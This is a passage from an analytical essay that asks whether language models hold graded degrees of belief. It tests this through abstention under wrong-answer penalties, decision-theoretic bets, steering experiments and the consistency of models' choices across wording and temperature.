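λ < (1/w) × c/(1 − c).

The table compares two agents facing the same question.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.8 | 0.6 |
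| Odds of being right | 4 | 1.5 |
| Weight on a lost point (w) | 1 | 0.375 |
| Expected utility of answering at λ = 3 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Expected utility of answering at λ = 9 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Penalty above which it abstains | 4 | 4 |

No penalty or additional question can distinguish these agents, because multiplying w and the odds on every question by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. The choices do reveal relative confidence. If an agent stops giving one answer when λ exceeds 1 and another when λ exceeds 4, it gives the second answer four times the odds of the first, provided that w stays the same.

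An agent might also value answering for its own sake, perhaps because its training rewarded answers. If answering is worth an extra 10 points to an agent with a credence of 0.7, it will answer until λ reaches about 36. Without that bonus, it would need a credence of 0.97 to keep answering up to the same λ.

Savage's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes preferences among all possible acts, including bets on other events. An experimenter could add one such bet after the model has given its answer. The model would choose between 1 point if its answer is right and 1 point if a random number from 1 to 100 is 70 or lower. Agent A should bet on its answer and Agent B on the random number. Both bets have the same prize and neither can lose points, so the weight an agent puts on losses doesn't affect its choice.

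### Why a model might not respond to the penalty

If a model's abstention rate doesn't change as the penalty rises, the model may have no degrees of belief and simply produce an answer or not. It may have degrees of belief but answer out of trained habit regardless of them. Its degrees of belief may be so close to 0 or 1 that none of the tested thresholds matter. Or it may not take the stated points into account when choosing whether to answer. The table shows what each explanation predicts in three further tests.

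| Explanation | Penalty raised far above the tested range | Another choice, such as whether to look up the answer | Points varied in a gamble with known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graded credence | Still answers | Unrelated to confidence | Choices change |
| Credence doesn't govern answering | Still answers | Varies with confidence | Choices change |
| Credences too extreme | Starts to abstain | Almost never looks it up | Choices change |
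| Points carry no weight | Still answers | Varies with confidence | Choices stay the same |

Raising the penalty distinguishes extreme credences from the other three explanations. A model with a credence of 0.999, for example, should keep answering until the penalty λ reaches 999. The gamble distinguishes the explanation that points carry no weight with the model from the rest. Looking at another of the model's choices distinguishes a model that has no credence from one whose credence doesn't govern whether it answers.

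Extreme credences are hard to rule out from stated confidence alone because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may act on a different probability from the one it states. But such credences would be very strange on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5-nano, for example, would have to have been nearly certain of answers that were nearly all wrong.

In one condition, Wu and colleagues gave no points for a right answer and took away a point for a wrong one. This tests whether the points matter to a model, regardless of the size of its credences, because any agent that minds losing points and is less than certain should refuse. The models usually answered the exam questions anyway. They can't have done so for lack of an estimate of their chance of being right, since refusing didn't require one. If these models' answering rate barely changes with the penalty, that is therefore only weak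 evidence that they lack credences.

The points seem to have some weight, since the models nearly always refused gambles with the same payoffs. The models may put a high value on answering exam questions that doesn't extend to opening boxes, or they may not use the points when they have a question to answer. In either case, a model could have a credence that doesn't govern its decision. In the steering experiments, changing a confidence signal changed how often a model abstained. This also favours a credence that doesn't govern the decision over the absence of any graded state, at least in the models that researchers have steered.

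### Why abstention might rise with the penalty

A model could abstain more as the penalty rises because it compares its degree of belief in an answer with the threshold. But it could also be treating a large penalty as a warning to be careful, or declining more of the questions that it has learned are hard.

Rescaling the payoffs, as Zong and colleagues did, can help show whether a model is using a credence or treating the stated penalty as a warning. A model that uses a credence should make the same decisions at every scale, while one that reacts to large numbers should abstain more as they grow. GPT-5 mini fits neither prediction, since its coverage fell after each rescaling but didn't fall steadily as the numbers grew.

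If a model treated a stated penalty only as a general warning, its abstention would rise about equally on easy and hard questions. If it relied on its sense of each question's difficulty, it would mostly decline the hard ones.

To separate a model's credence from a question's difficulty, an experiment must keep the question the same and change the evidence available to the model. If the prompt supplies a fact that settles an obscure question, the model's credence in its answer should rise, even though most models would get the question wrong without it. A model that decides whether to answer based only on the question's obscurity would still decline to answer.

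In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to predict abstention from a model's confidence on a single run, the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant outside knowledge and features of the question's text. They measured difficulty by giving GPT-4o each multiple-choice question 20 times, with the options in different orders, and taking the share it got right. Confidence had an effect roughly ten times as large as the other predictors. This shows that confidence matters to abstention, but the prompt urged caution without stating a penalty, so it doesn't show that a model compares its confidence with a stated threshold.

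A sense of difficulty can amount to a credence. A doctor who knows only that a test is right 70% of the time can reasonably be 70% sure of its result. Similarly, a model that has learned that it gets 70% of questions of a certain kind right, and acts on that figure, has a rough credence in each answer. A sense of difficulty differs from a credence when the model knows the answer to only one of two equally obscure questions but treats both the same. OLMo 3, as Moon trained it, may do this, because labels showing its own accuracy helped it no more than labels from another model.

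### If confidence guides only some choices

The best case for credences in language models is that some of their internal states may do what credences do, which is to come in degrees, bear some relation to the truth, and help to cause decisions. Keeling and Street explain that if this role is what makes something a credence, both brains and computers can have them. They were unconvinced by earlier experiments in which researchers predicted whether a statement was true from a model's internal activity, because that activity might reflect something other than belief, or a belief without degrees. The newer steering experiments go further by showing that changing a graded signal also changes the model's decisions.

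On this view, a model that ignores a stated penalty can still have degrees of belief. People also fail to act on their doubts, for example by guessing in an exam that penalises wrong answers, and nobody concludes that they have no doubts.

Kumaran and colleagues' steering may have pushed the model directly towards answering or abstaining, as well as changing its confidence. They built their steering pattern by comparing 25 trials with a large gap between the model's confidence in its best option and the probability it gave to abstaining with 25 trials where that gap was small. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. In a later study, Kumaran partly addressed this objection by taking patterns from the model's activity before any mention of abstention. Steering with these patterns still changed the model's decisions.

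His later results raise another difficulty. A credence should both track the truth and predict the decision, but different signals did each best. The probability of the chosen option's letter alone accounted for 42–87% of the variation in correctness that his confidence measures jointly explained, and verbal confidence typically for about 2%. For abstention, letter probabilities alone accounted for 0.5–24%, and the stronger of two verbal measures for 16–64%.

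Someone who thinks models have degrees of belief could reply that both measures may be imperfect readings of a single state. The two measures shared between 35% and 56% of the explained variation in abstention, and Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a richer internal representation that neither fully captures. This reply is reasonable, but it means that neither measure can simply be taken as the model's credence.

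### If choices don't fit together

The case for requiring consistency is that a credence should explain more than one choice. If a model's credence is 0.8, that number should predict its choices at both λ = 3 and λ = 9, and when the same payoffs are described differently. A separate number for each prompt would only restate what the model did. Moon's small models fail this test badly, since rewording a 75% threshold in equivalent terms changed their abstention rate by up to 25 percentage points. A behaviourist would say that such models have no credences in their answers.

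The problem also affects the probabilities inside the model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these are probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word), not measures of how strongly the model believes something. Treating them as degrees of belief still requires an explanation of how the two are related. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, reordering the same four options changed GPT-4o's confidence as well as its accuracy, but a degree of belief about who won an award shouldn't depend on the position of the winner's name in a list.

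These probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting that pushes them further apart or closer together. If a model gives one of two options a 90% probability, doubling the temperature reduces it to 75%. Keeling and Street suggest that the training temperature, typically 1, may be a non-arbitrary choice. Kumaran and colleagues instead chose the temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. Fitting to the correct answers in this way set the percentages but left the model's ranking of answers unchanged.

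However, complete consistency is too strict a requirement. Most people's choices sometimes depend on wording, so by this standard most people would have no credences. A credence that fluctuates slightly could also reverse an agent's choices near the threshold. It is more plausible to treat consistency as a matter of degree, so that a credence explains more when it predicts more of an agent's choices.

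Consistency isn't enough for a mentalist either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports the objection that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms even if its preferences had little to do with its actual beliefs, and replies that beliefs and desires still seem the best explanation of such preferences. That reply is weaker for language models because researchers can sometimes identify another cause. For instance, Moon's external threshold is consistent because a program applies it, and it would stay consistent if the scores were random numbers, provided they stayed fixed.

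The evidence therefore supports the claim that some larger models have graded internal states that are related to whether an answer is right and that influence whether the model gives it. It doesn't yet support assigning one of these models a single credence in an answer and using that credence to predict what the model will do under a new penalty or wording.
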